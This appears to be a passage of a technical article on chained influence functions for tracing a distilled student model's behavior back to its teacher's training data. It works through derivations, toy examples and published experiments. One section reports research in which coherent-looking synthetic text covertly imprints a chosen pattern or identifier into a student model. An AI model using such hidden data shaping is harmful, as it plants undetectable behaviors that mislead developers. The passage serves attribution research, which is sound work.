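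For plain cross-entropy, the fully corrected loss reduces algebraically to the ordinary loss on the labels. This loss doesn't depend on the teacher, so $C$ is zero and no teacher example has any chained influence. Dao and colleagues found that the full correction often adds too much variance, so they use a partial one, which keeps some of the link between teacher and student. They also keep the teacher from labeling data it trained on. Together, the two changes raised students' AUC by up to 4% on five tabular datasets. Those experiments measured accuracy and did not trace influence.

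### A student with one weight

The teacher from the earlier example is the line $y = \theta x$ with slope 1.333. Suppose its student has a different architecture: it predicts $\phi u^2$, a curve. It trains on the teacher's outputs at $u = 1$ and $u = 2$, with half the squared error as its loss. The best weight is

$$\phi = \frac{1^2\cdot\theta + 2^2\cdot 2\theta}{1^4 + 2^4} = \frac{9}{17}\,\theta \approx 0.706$$

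The target measurement is the student's prediction at $u = 3$, which is $9\phi$, or 6.353. (The teacher predicts 4, so the student extrapolates badly.)

The formula needs five numbers. The gradient of the measurement is 9. The student's Hessian is the average of $u^4$, which is 8.5. The cross-derivative is minus the average of $u^2 \cdot u$, which is −4.5, since $u^2$ and $u$ are the two models' Jacobians. The teacher's Hessian is 2 and the gradient of the loss on (1,3) is −1.667, as before. The chained influence of (1,3) is therefore

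$$9 \times \frac{1}{8.5} \times (-4.5) \times \frac{1}{2} \times (-1.667) = 3.971$$

Multiplying by −1/3 gives an estimated change of −1.324 when the point is removed. Refitting both models gives −1.588.

| Teacher point removed | Estimated change in the student's prediction at 3 | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | +0.265 | +0.318 |
| (2,2) | +1.059 | +3.176 |
| (1,3) | −1.324 | −1.588 |

All of the error comes from the teacher's stage. The student's weight is exactly 9/17 of the teacher's slope, so a linear approximation to the student's stage has no error. The teacher's ranking error for (1,3) and (2,2) carries over to the student. Training the student with cross-entropy would usually add a second error, because the student's best weights would not be a linear function of the teacher's.

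Removing (1,3) lowers the teacher's prediction at 3 by exactly 1, a smaller change than in the student's prediction. A teacher training example can therefore affect the student's behavior more than it affects the same behavior in the teacher.

The estimated change also depends on the student's training prompts. If the student trained only at $u = 1$, its weight would equal the teacher's slope and the estimated change would be −2.5. Training only at $u = 2$ would give −1.25. Adding a third prompt at $u = 0$, where both models always output zero, would not affect the estimate.

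### Testing the chain on pretraining and fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues considered two kinds of fine-tuning. In the first, the developer freezes the layers that a model learned in pretraining and trains new layers on top of them. The frozen layers play the role that the teacher's weights play in distillation, because they stay fixed while the new layers train and determine what those layers learn. The formula contains the same kind of cross-derivative, here of the fine-tuning loss with respect to the new and frozen layers.

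It also has an extra term, because the frozen layers are part of the final model and affect its output directly. The distillation formula lacks this term, since a student normally runs without its teacher.

The researchers tested the estimates on small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), the network first learned to tell birds from frogs, then learned the other eight classes. On MNIST (handwritten digits), it first learned the digits 0 to 3, then the other six. The second stage used 5,000 images in each case. The researchers removed one pretraining image at a time, reran both stages, and compared the change in total test loss with the estimate.

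| Test | Correlation with the actual change |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pretrained layers frozen | 0.62 |
| MNIST, pretrained layers frozen | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained layers updated | 0.40 |
| MNIST, frozen, with the Hessians replaced by identity matrices | 0.17 |

These experiments test a complete two-stage chain, but without distillation. They show that the joined formula can produce scores that correlate with actual changes across two neural networks, and the last row shows that much of this correlation on MNIST depends on the Hessians. The estimates are still rough, since a correlation of 0.62 means that the scores account for about 38% of the variation in the actual changes.

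Chen and colleagues also started each retraining run from the original trained model's weights and continued for a limited number of steps: 100 per stage for MNIST, and 6,000 and then 3,000 for CIFAR-10 with frozen layers. This is a fair test of where a nearby optimum moves, which is what the formula describes. But a run from new random weights could end at a different optimum, so the results do not show how well the scores would predict the outcome of a full rerun.

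Using the scores to clean the pretraining data had little effect. Removing the 10% of CIFAR-10 pretraining images with the most harmful scores raised accuracy on the second task from 58.15% to 58.36%, while removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%. Chen and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures.

Two other experiments measured how much influence reaches the second stage. When both tasks were to tell birds from frogs, the average size of a pretraining image's score was 0.055, compared with 0.025 when the second task was to tell automobiles from deer. In the other experiment, tripling the fine-tuning data and training steps lowered the average from 0.22 to 0.15. Neither experiment tested the comparable result for distillation, which would be that a teacher example matters more when the prompts resemble it.

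### When the second stage starts from the first stage's weights

In the second kind of fine-tuning, the pretrained layers keep training, so the first stage supplies only a starting point. This is a problem for the formula because the fine-tuning loss does not depend on that starting point. If the loss has a single minimum, training reaches it from any start, and the pretraining data have no influence. Real networks have many minima and usually end near where they began, so the pretraining data can still affect the result.

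Chen and colleagues get around this by pretending that fine-tuning also minimized a proximity term, a penalty on the squared distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones. The CIFAR-10 correlation of 0.40 comes from this version. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, extend it to language models in which every weight changes during fine-tuning. Their assumed objective is

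$$\theta^{\text{ft}} = \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^{\text{pt}}\|^2$$

where "pt" and "ft" stand for pretraining and fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The cross-derivative of this objective is simply $-\alpha I$. Their published score is

$$\nabla m(\theta^{\text{ft}})^\top\, (H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I)^{-1}\, H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_{\text{pt}}(z, \theta^{\text{pt}})$$

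Here $m$ is the loss on an answer and the formula has no minus sign, so an example that makes the answer more likely scores positive. Bao and colleagues also drop the factor $\alpha$ from the cross-derivative because they care only about how examples rank. Dropping it doesn't affect the ranking, but the scores no longer predict the size of any change. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the true influence under their assumption also approaches zero, but the published score may not.

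The penalty amounts to an assumption that the weights stay where pretraining put them unless the fine-tuning data move them. If the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$ in some direction, a small shift in the pretrained weights along that direction moves the final weights by a fraction $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$ of the shift. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the fraction is 99% where the curvature is $10^{-6}$ and 1% where it is $10^{-2}$. The assumption is plausible, but the actual training included no such penalty.

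To check the assumption, Bao and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models with their pretrained originals, BLOOMZ-560m with BLOOM-560m and dolly-v2-3b with Pythia-2.8b. The distance between the weights was at most 8% of the size of the original weights, so the fine-tuned models do lie close to their starting points. But the formula depends on how the fine-tuned models would have moved if their starting points had been different, which this comparison does not establish.

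### Tracing facts through BLOOMZ

Bao and colleagues tested the scores by tracing facts. They turned known facts into questions, such as where a certain person was born, and measured the loss of BLOOMZ-560m on the correct answers. For each question, the goal was to rank the sentences stating the fact above the other candidates. The candidates were the sentences stating the fact, the 100 best matches by word overlap, 100 random sentences about facts with the same answer, and 100 other random sentences. The researchers ran three trials of 200 questions each.

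With very little damping, the two-stage score found the correct sentences better than every other method tested. Damping is a small constant added to a Hessian's diagonal to make the matrix invertible. The two-stage score beat single-stage influence, which uses only the fine-tuned model, at damping values of $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$, but the difference was small at $10^{-4}$. When damping is large relative to the curvature, each inverse becomes roughly a multiple of the identity matrix, and both scores reduce to comparing gradients.

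Even the best retrieval results were far from perfect. This may be partly because the model had the correct answer among its top three guesses for only 46% of the questions. For the rest, the method had to find the source of knowledge that the model may not have had.

The test also gives credit for finding sentences that state the fact, though these may not be the ones that taught it to the model. In the terms used earlier, it checks a contributive method against corroborative labels. Bao and colleagues did not retrain the model without the high-scoring sentences. The sentences came from a dataset that stands in for the Wikipedia part of BLOOM's pretraining data. That Wikipedia part mentions 97% of the answers, but BLOOM may not have trained on the exact sentences in the dataset.

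One of their case studies shows that an article can score high on influence and still contradict the model's answer. When asked where fortune cookies come from, dolly-v2-3b answered China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score is clearly relevant, but it says that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that bakers in Kyoto made similar ones in the 19th century. For this study the researchers first narrowed Wikipedia to articles similar in meaning to the question, so the search could not have found an influential article on another subject.

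### Students with a different architecture

The proximity term has no meaning for most distilled students. A distance between two sets of weights requires each weight in one model to have a counterpart in the other, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student have no such correspondence. Even two models of equal size could behave identically and be far apart by this measure, because reordering a network's hidden units can change its weights a lot without changing its outputs.

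The cross-derivative for probabilities avoids the problem because it links the models through their outputs. $J_T$ converts a change in the teacher's weights into a change in its logits, and $J_S^\top$ converts the resulting change in the targets into a change in the gradient for the student's weights. The models must share a set of tokens and a set of prompts, but they can have different functional forms, such as a line and a parabola.

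Some students, such as the smaller Ministral 3 models, inherit weights from a parent and then train on its logits. If an investigator accepts the proximity assumption for the inherited weights, the student's loss has two terms that depend on the parent, and their cross-derivatives add. This follows from the formula, but neither Chen's nor Bao's experiments include such a student.

### Influence methods that stop partway

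Several distillation methods already use influence functions, though to train better students rather than to trace their behavior. Many of them work in a setting where the teacher and the student train on the same inputs. There an example $z$ has two paths to the student, and the same extra weight on it in both training sets has the influence

$$\nabla_\phi m^\top H_S^{-1}\, C\, H_T^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z)\;-\;\nabla_\phi m^\top H_S^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi \ell_S(z)$$

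where $\ell_S(z)$ is the student's loss on $z$. The first term is the effect through the teacher. The second is the ordinary single-stage influence of $z$ as one of the student's own training examples. The existing methods compute the second term, or something like it, or stay entirely within the teacher.

*Distill on a Diet* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IF-Beta, a method that computes influence using only the teacher. It scores each training image by the image's influence on itself in a slightly modified copy of the teacher, and treats the score as a measure of difficulty. A learned rule then uses the scores to choose a smaller set of images for distillation. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the method consistently beat other ways of choosing images. A teacher-side score can therefore help select data, but it contains no information about any particular behavior of the student.

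*Knowledge Distillation with Adapted Weight* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents KD-AIF, which computes the second term almost exactly as written, including the inverse of the student's Hessian. The measurement is the student's average loss on a validation set. KD-AIF converts each example's score into a weight between 0 and 2, with higher weights for examples that lower this loss, and uses these weights when updating both models. In the paper's formulation, the student's best parameters are a function of the teacher's, but the algorithm holds the student fixed while updating the teacher. It never computes how the student would respond to a change in the teacher, so $C$ does not appear.

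*Tailoring Instructions to Student's Learning Levels Boosts Knowledge Distillation* (Ren, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) comes closer. Its "distillation influence" again scores the student's own examples, using the dot product of the gradient from distilling on one example and the gradient of the validation loss. It has no Hessian because it considers a single training step. Using these scores as weights in the teacher's training raised a six-layer student's average on a set of language tasks from 81.6 with ordinary distillation to 83.4. This result supports the scores as a training aid, but it doesn't test whether they predict the effect of removing an example.

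In analyzing an earlier method, Ren and colleagues also calculate how the student's validation loss depends on the teacher's weights after one student update. In the notation used here, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights at the rate $-\eta C$ per unit of change in the teacher's, where $C$ is the cross-derivative. The full calculation, which covers the whole of training, has $-H_S^{-1}C$ instead. They then use the one-step result to update the teacher. Tracing would require one more factor, $H_T^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$, which connects the teacher's weights to its training data.

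Their method also includes a shortcut that a chained estimate could use. $C$ is far too large to store for any sizable pair of models, but the estimate needs only the product of $C^\top$ with one vector $v$. Ren and colleagues approximate such a product by moving the student's weights slightly along $v$, then slightly the other way, and comparing the distillation loss at the two positions:

$$C^\top v \approx \nabla_\theta\,\frac{L_S(\phi + \delta v, \theta) - L_S(\phi - \delta v, \theta)}{2\delta}$$

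where $\delta$ is a small number. On one task this cut training time from 117 minutes to 11, while the student's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 90.7 to 90.4. In their method $v$ is the gradient of the validation loss. Setting $v = H_S^{-1}\nabla_\phi m$ instead would give the product that the chained estimate needs.

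## The chain when the teacher passes on sampled text

The derivation for probabilities fails when the student trains on sampled text. Once the text exists, changing the teacher's weights no longer changes the student's loss, so the cross-derivative $C$ is zero, and so is every influence computed from it.

The average over draws still changes smoothly. If a teacher's probability of answering A rather than B rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the simple sampler described earlier switches 1% of draws from B to A and leaves the rest unchanged.

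Unlike sampled tokens, the noisy labels in the one-weight example moved with $\theta$, because each was $\theta u$ plus a fixed error. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) calls differentiating through the sample a pathwise derivative and says it needs a differentiable path from the random numbers to the sample. Tokens have no such path, but their probabilities are differentiable, which is enough for the chain.

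### The score-function gradient

Start with one prompt $u$ and a number $f(x)$ for each possible reply $x$, such as the reply's effect on the student. The average of $f$ depends on the teacher's weights only through the probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x\mid u) f(x) = \sum_x f(x)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x\mid u) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x\mid u)\big]$$

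The last step uses $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which follows from the rule for differentiating a logarithm. It turns a sum over every possible reply, which is infeasible to compute, into an average that anyone with the teacher can estimate from its sampled replies. Statisticians call the gradient of a log-probability the score, so the method is called the score-function estimator. In reinforcement learning it is known as REINFORCE.

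The score averages to zero, because probabilities always sum to 1 and a rise in one reply's probability lowers the others:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x\mid u)\big] = \sum_x \nabla_\theta p_\theta(x\mid u) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Now let the teacher answer $n$ prompts independently, giving a synthetic dataset $X = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The log-probability of the dataset is the sum of the log-probabilities of its examples, so the average measurement has the gradient

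$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[m(\phi(X))] = \mathbb{E}\Big[m(\phi(X)) \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i\mid u_i)\Big]$$

This is exact, but it credits every example with the behavior of the whole student. To separate the examples, let $X_{-i}$ be the dataset without $x_i$. A student trained on $X_{-i}$ does not depend on $x_i$, so its measurement multiplied by the score of $x_i$ averages to zero. Subtracting that product leaves the gradient unchanged:

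$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[m(\phi(X))] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \big(m(\phi(X)) - m(\phi(X_{-i}))\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i\mid u_i)\Big]$$

The difference in the inner brackets is the effect of including $x_i$, which the student-side score $\tau$ approximates. Here the weight on a synthetic example is its number of copies, so 1 keeps the example as it is and 0 removes it. With this convention, $\tau(x_i)$ is the influence from the single-stage formula divided by $n$, and it can replace the difference directly.

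The teacher-side score is the single-stage influence of $z$ on the log-probability of $x$:

$$s(z,x) = -\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x\mid u)^\top H_T^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

By the chain rule,

$$I^{\text{chain}}_m(z) \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \tau(x_i)\, s(z, x_i)\Big]$$

The estimate multiplies each synthetic example's effect on the student's behavior by the effect of $z$ on the teacher's log-probability of writing that example, then adds the products over all the examples. A teacher example gets positive credit for making text more likely if the text raises the measurement, and for making text less likely if the text lowers it. Published work goes as far as the gradient with respect to the teacher's weights. Multiplying by $s$, which brings in $z$, is an extension that no retraining experiment has tested.

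The result agrees with the formula for probabilities. If the replies are one token long and $\ell_S(x)$ is the student's loss on a reply, the cross-derivative for probabilities can be written as

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\phi \ell_S(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x\mid u)^\top\big]$$

Substituting this into the earlier chain gives the expected sum of $\tau$ times $s$. Sampling adds noise to the estimate but leaves its average the same. For longer replies, the two formulas differ because the one for probabilities holds the preceding text fixed at each position, while the one for samples also counts $z$'s effect on how the teacher's replies begin.

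Both $\tau$ and $s$ must match the pipeline the developer actually ran. If the developer sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which doubles every logit before the softmax, then $s$ must use the log-probabilities at that temperature. A filter also changes the distribution of the student's examples.

The set of possible outputs also must not depend on the weights. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* gives the example of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$. The derivative of its average, $\theta/2$, is 1/2, but the score-function formula gives −1/2. Samplers that keep only the most probable tokens can cause a similar error, because a small change in the weights can move a token into or out of the permitted set. A sampler that always picks the most probable token has no useful derivative.

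### A teacher with two replies

Suppose a teacher replies A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and that $z$ raises A's logit by one unit per unit of extra weight and does not change B's logit. A's log-probability then rises at a rate of $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, and B's falls at a rate of 0.6. Suppose also that each A in the training set raises the student's measurement by 2 and each B lowers it by 1.

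| Reply | Probability | $\tau$ | $s$ | $\tau \times s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +2 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The expected effect is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.72$ per draw. A direct calculation gives the same answer. The probability of A rises at the rate $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, and replacing a B with an A raises the measurement by 3, so the effect is $0.24 \times 3 = 0.72$.

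An investigator sees only one set of draws. If six of ten draws are A's, the expected number, the total is $6 \times 0.8 + 4 \times 0.6 = 7.2$. If eight are A's, the total is 7.6, which is still close to 7.2.

Adding 10 to both student-side scores makes them 12 and 9, as could happen if every reply, whatever its content, taught the student the right answer format. Replacing a B with an A still gains 3, so the expected effect is still 0.72 per draw. But the products are now +4.8 and −5.4, and the contributions from the added 10 cancel only when the sample contains the expected mix. Six A's still give 7.2, but eight give 27.6 and four give −13.2, which has the wrong sign.

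### Subtracting a baseline

The added 10 multiplies the sum of the teacher-side scores. That sum is zero on average, but in the sample with eight A's it is $8 \times 0.4 - 2 \times 0.6 = 2$, which adds 20 to the estimate. The remedy is to subtract a baseline close to the typical $\tau$ from every $\tau$ before multiplying. Subtracting any constant leaves the expected result unchanged because the teacher-side scores sum to zero on average.

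The average score is the obvious choice for the constant. *Collective is different* (2025), a study of how patterns form in groups, gives a formula for the constant that minimizes the variance, which for a single $z$ is $\mathbb{E}[\tau s^2]/\mathbb{E}[s^2]$. With the original scores, this constant is 0.2, and every draw then contributes exactly 0.72.

The table compares estimates from ten draws. The first row uses the whole student's measurement for every reply, as in the exact formula, assuming that the replies' effects add up.

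| Score given to each reply | Expected total | Six A's | Eight A's | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole student's measurement | 7.2 | 0 | 28 | 15.0 |
| $\tau$ | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| $\tau + 10$ | 7.2 | 7.2 | 27.6 | 15.8 |
| $\tau$ minus its average, 0.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| $\tau$ minus 0.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |

Subtracting the average makes the original scores slightly noisier, because they were already close to the best baseline. The shifted scores give the same result after the subtraction, which removes almost all of their noise. Without the subtraction, bringing the standard error down to a tenth of the effect would take about 4,800 draws with the shifted scores, compared with two with the original scores.

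The baseline for an example must not depend on that example. This rules out some convenient choices, because $\tau$ comes from a student trained on the whole dataset, so changing one reply can change the scores of the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same problem in reinforcement learning in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. GRPO, a common method for training language models, generates $K$ replies to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from each reply's reward. If each reward depends on the whole group, the expected update gains an extra term, the reply's effect on the other rewards with weight $-1/(K-1)$, so the method favors replies that lower the other replies' rewards.

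The error can be large. Gao and colleagues used groups of two to train a 9-billion-parameter model to match the spread of human answers to opinion questions. Training raised the model's squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, as the model settled on the majority answer. With a corrected estimator, the error fell to 0.08.

For a chained estimate, each $\tau$ already measures an example's effect on the final behavior, so the other examples' scores should have no weight. Excluding the example from the average does not remove the bias, because the remaining scores still come from a student that trained on it. A baseline from a separate dataset and student avoids this. The bias is probably small in a large dataset, because one example barely changes another's score, but near-duplicate replies to the same prompt could be an exception.

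No baseline helps much with rare text. The passage from the earlier test case had about a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 outputs. In about 99 datasets out of 100, the sum has no term for the passage, so the estimate misses its effect. In the remaining one, the term is about 100 times its average contribution. Long replies also add noise, because $s$ is a sum over tokens, many of which may be unrelated to the behavior.

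### Two tempting shortcuts

An investigator could save work by tracing only the synthetic example with the highest $\tau$ back to the teacher's data. In the two-reply example, following only A gives 0.48 of the total 0.72. This shortcut can also get the sign wrong. Suppose one synthetic example has a $\tau$ of 5 and an $s$ of 0.1, so it contributes +0.5. A thousand others each have a $\tau$ of 0.02 and an $s$ of −0.1, because $z$ makes them less likely. Together they contribute −2, so the total is −1.5.

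Influence is often spread out in this way. In the queries Grosse and colleagues examined, which covered a single training stage, the top 1% of training sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence. If a student's scores are similarly spread, following only the top 1% of its dataset would leave out about half of the positive influence or more.

The other shortcut is to multiply the absolute values of the scores. If A and B both had a $\tau$ of +2, it would make no difference which one the teacher wrote, so the true effect of $z$ would be zero, but the shortcut would give 0.96 per draw.

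Attribution methods often use the cosine of the angle between two gradients instead of their dot product, which preserves the score's sign but not its size. *Influcoder* (2026) does this to avoid giving too much weight to examples with large gradients. This can be sensible when ranking examples within one stage, but a chained estimate has to add the products, so their sizes matter.

For instance, suppose a second prompt has the same two replies with the same probabilities, but student-side scores of +0.02 and −0.01. Another teacher example, $z'$, raises A's logit on that prompt by two units. Its true effect is 0.0144, a fiftieth of $z$'s. If we replace every $\tau$ with its sign, +1 or −1, $z$ scores 0.48 and $z'$ scores 0.96, so the ranking reverses.

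GRPO usually normalizes too, dividing the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that this helps training by adapting the step size to each prompt. But *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the division makes models overconfident when they predict random outcomes, while GRPO without it stays approximately unbiased. For tracing, the division makes prompts that hardly affect the student count as much as prompts that affect it strongly, as in the example with $z'$.

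### Meta Pseudo Labels

*Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2020), an early method from image classification, multiplies a student-side score by the teacher's score-function gradient. It trains a teacher and a student side by side. The teacher samples a label for an unlabeled image, and the student takes one training step on that label. The teacher then raises the label's probability if the step reduced the student's loss on a batch of correctly labeled images, and lowers it if the loss increased.

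The size of the teacher's update depends on a single number,

$$h = \eta\,\nabla_\phi L(\phi')^\top \nabla_\phi \ell_S(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the student's learning rate, $L$ is its loss on the correctly labeled batch, and $\phi'$ is its weights after the step. If both gradients point the same way, training on the sampled label also lowered the loss on the correct labels, and $h$ is positive. This is $\tau$ for a single step, with the negative of $L$ as the target measurement. To improve the student, the teacher moves along $h\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x\mid u)$.

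With labels for only 10% of ImageNet, a student trained this way reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for a standard method with the same architecture. In smaller experiments, Pham and colleagues could also pass on the teacher's full probabilities, and found that doing so made no significant difference to performance. This is consistent with the two formulas having the same average, but it is a weak test because very different gradients can produce equally accurate students.

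They replaced the dot product in $h$ with a cosine because the dot product ranged from about −50,000 to 50,000 and made training unstable. The cosine keeps the sign, which is enough in training to decide whether a label should become more likely, but it discards the size, which a chained estimate needs for tracing. They also subtracted a moving average of $h$ as a baseline, which improved results only slightly.

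$h$ measures only a label's immediate effect, so it does not capture effects that emerge later in training. The teacher also changes throughout training, so there is no fixed teacher whose data an investigator could trace. Pham and colleagues did not need to trace the teacher's data because their aim was a better student.

### Scores from a whole training run

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, extended the idea to language models and many student training steps. Their work is the closest published use of the gradient in the chained estimate. They train a generator, which acts as the teacher, to write text that gives a student a chosen measurable property. The direct approach would be to generate a dataset, train a student on it and use the student's measurement as one reward for the whole dataset. They estimate that this could take thousands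 of times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Each synthetic example gets its own reward, $\tau$, which is the derivative of the measurement with respect to that example's weight in the student's training. This derivative is computed exactly by differentiating through every step of the student's training run, which requires neither a Hessian nor a student that has reached a minimum.

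To justify the substitution, they define a surrogate objective. Let $F(\theta)$ be the average measurement of students trained on fresh text from a generator with weights $\theta$. The surrogate keeps text from a generator with weights $\theta_0$ and changes only how much each example counts:

$$F'(\theta, \theta_0) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim p_{\theta_0}}\big[m(\phi(w, X))\big], \qquad w_i = \frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_i)}$$

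If a change in the generator's weights makes a reply twice as likely, fresh datasets contain twice as many copies of it on average. In the surrogate, the existing copies count double. At $\theta = \theta_0$ every weight is 1, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta F' = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \tau(x_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i)\Big]$$

The sum inside the brackets is therefore an unbiased estimate of the surrogate's gradient. The remaining question is how close that gradient is to the gradient of $F$. The student's average training gradient is the same under both objectives, but its variance is not, since one copy with double weight is a noisier influence on training than two separate copies. For a student trained for $T$ steps with batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$, the theorem bounds the difference:

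$$\sup_{\theta_0}\big\|\nabla_\theta F(\theta_0) - \nabla_\theta F'(\theta_0, \theta_0)\big\| = O\big(\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T}\big)$$

Larger batches reduce the first term, and lower learning rates reduce both. For one set of experiments, with 96 steps of 1,024 examples each, the first term is about 0.005 and the second about 0.2. The theorem multiplies these terms by unspecified constants, so they are not error estimates, but they suggest that larger batches would not have helped much.

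The theorem requires the following:

- The first and second derivatives of the generator's log-probabilities are bounded, and the surrogate is smooth in the generator's weights.
- The student trains with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, which moves the weights by a fixed multiple of the gradient.
- The student's loss is smooth and convex, and its gradients do not grow without limit.
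- The student's gradients vary by at least some minimum amount in every direction.
- The target measurement is bounded and changes at a limited rate as the student's weights change.

The theorem does not strictly cover any of the paper's language models, because a neural network's loss is not convex. The theorem is also for the plain score-function update, while the experiments use GRPO.

A bound on this gradient also limits the error that the surrogate adds to a chained estimate, though Thrush and colleagues do not derive that limit. If the gradients differ by at most $\delta$, the influence of $z$ differs by at most $\delta$ times the length of $H_T^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$. That length can be large where the teacher's loss is nearly flat, so a small gradient error does not guarantee a small influence error.

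### A pattern, a language and an identifier

In all the experiments, the generator started as a small Llama 3.2 model instructed to paraphrase English Wikipedia articles. The instructions did not mention the target. The student was GPT-2 for some targets and another copy of Llama 3.2 for others. The inner run (the student training used to compute the rewards) lasted up to 96 steps for GPT-2. Limited computing power restricted it to one step for Llama.

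| Target | Student | Result with Adam in the inner run |
|---|---|---|
| A 21-by-21 QR code in the output weights | GPT-2 | Scannable code, in the only run |
| A 6-by-7 image of "67" in the output weights | GPT-2 | Perfect only with 96 inner steps, on the second attempt |
| A smaller norm for the output weights | GPT-2 | Norm fell, but progress stopped early with one inner step |
| Low loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian text | Llama 3.2 | Generator wrote in the correct language |
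| Low loss on one 32-character identifier (a UUID) | Llama 3.2 | Generator learned to write the identifier |

Each pixel of the QR code was the sign of the change in one of 441 weights. The paraphrases that produced the "67" still read coherently, so nobody could have found the cause by looking for a 6 and a 7 in them.

The choice of optimizer in the inner run mattered a great deal. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Thrush and colleagues also tried SGD, with up to 14 learning rates, but the generator never wrote any part of the identifier more often than before and did not learn to write in the target languages. They also compared 1, 8 and 96 inner steps on the "67" and norm targets, with the total number of synthetic examples held fixed for the "67". More steps tended to give better and more stable results,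 although the relationship was weak.

For a single step of SGD, $\tau$ reduces to the dot product of two gradients, as in Meta Pseudo Labels. This is the standard influence formula without its Hessian. Adam adds further terms even for a single step. An investigator who ignores the optimizer when computing $\tau$ for a student trained with Adam may therefore start the chain with poor scores.

SGD's scores were still somewhat useful. In a longer test, Thrush and colleagues continued training Llama on 10 million tokens from each generator. Llama's perplexity on Spanish passages started at 204. It fell to 31 with text from the generator trained with Adam in the inner run, and to 54 with text from the SGD version, even though that generator had not learned to write in Spanish.

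### From the generator to its own training data

Thrush and colleagues use the gradient to update the generator, and their method ends there. Attribution needs the same gradient for a different purpose. Call it $g$:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \tau(x_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i)\Big], \qquad I^{\text{chain}}_m(z) \approx -g^\top H_T^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

The vector $g$ gives the direction in which changing the generator's weights would most increase the student's measurement. The missing calculation would estimate how far each of the generator's own training examples pushed its weights in that direction. It requires the generator's training data, the gradient of its loss on each example and an approximation to its Hessian. The paper provides none of these, and Meta has not released Llama 3.2's training data.

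The experiments are strong evidence that $\tau$ and the score-function gradient together point in a useful direction, but weaker evidence about the accuracy of any single estimate. The generator took many small steps, with fresh text and scores each time, so later steps could correct earlier errors. GRPO also rescaled the rewards. An attribution, by contrast, has to get the sign and relative size right for each teacher example, usually from a single existing dataset.

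*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) later reused the per-example rewards as one of four ways to search for training data with unexpected effects. It found 6,575 datasets that each raised the rate of one of eight target behaviors. It also does not trace those behaviors back to the generator's own training data.

A retraining test of the full formula would probably have to remove a group of teacher documents, since the effect of removing just one would be too small to detect. But if removing the group changes much of the synthetic dataset, the linear approximation may no longer hold.

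## Computing the chain for large models

With a million synthetic examples and a million teacher examples, the chained estimate is a sum over a trillion pairs. Because the sum is linear in the teacher's gradients, an investigator can sum the contributions of the synthetic examples first and then go through the teacher's data once, without computing each pair separately.

### The order of computation

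1. Compute the student-side score $\tau$ of every synthetic example. With the influence formula, this means multiplying the gradient of the target measurement by $H_S^{-1}$ and taking the dot product of the result with each synthetic example's gradient.
2. Subtract a baseline $b$ from the scores and compute one gradient on the teacher: $g = \sum_i (\tau(x_i) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i\mid u_i)$.
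3. Multiply by the teacher's inverse Hessian: $w = H_T^{-1} g$.
4. For each teacher example, take a dot product: $I^{\text{chain}}_m(z) \approx -w^\top \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$.

By step 2 the scores are fixed numbers, so $g$ is the gradient of the teacher's log-probability of the synthetic dataset, with each example weighted by its score. Ordinary training code can compute $g$ in batches. If the student trained on the teacher's probabilities, $-C^\top H_S^{-1}\nabla_\phi m$ replaces $g$, and the last two steps stay the same.

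| Work on the teacher, for a million examples of each kind | All pairs | One combined gradient |
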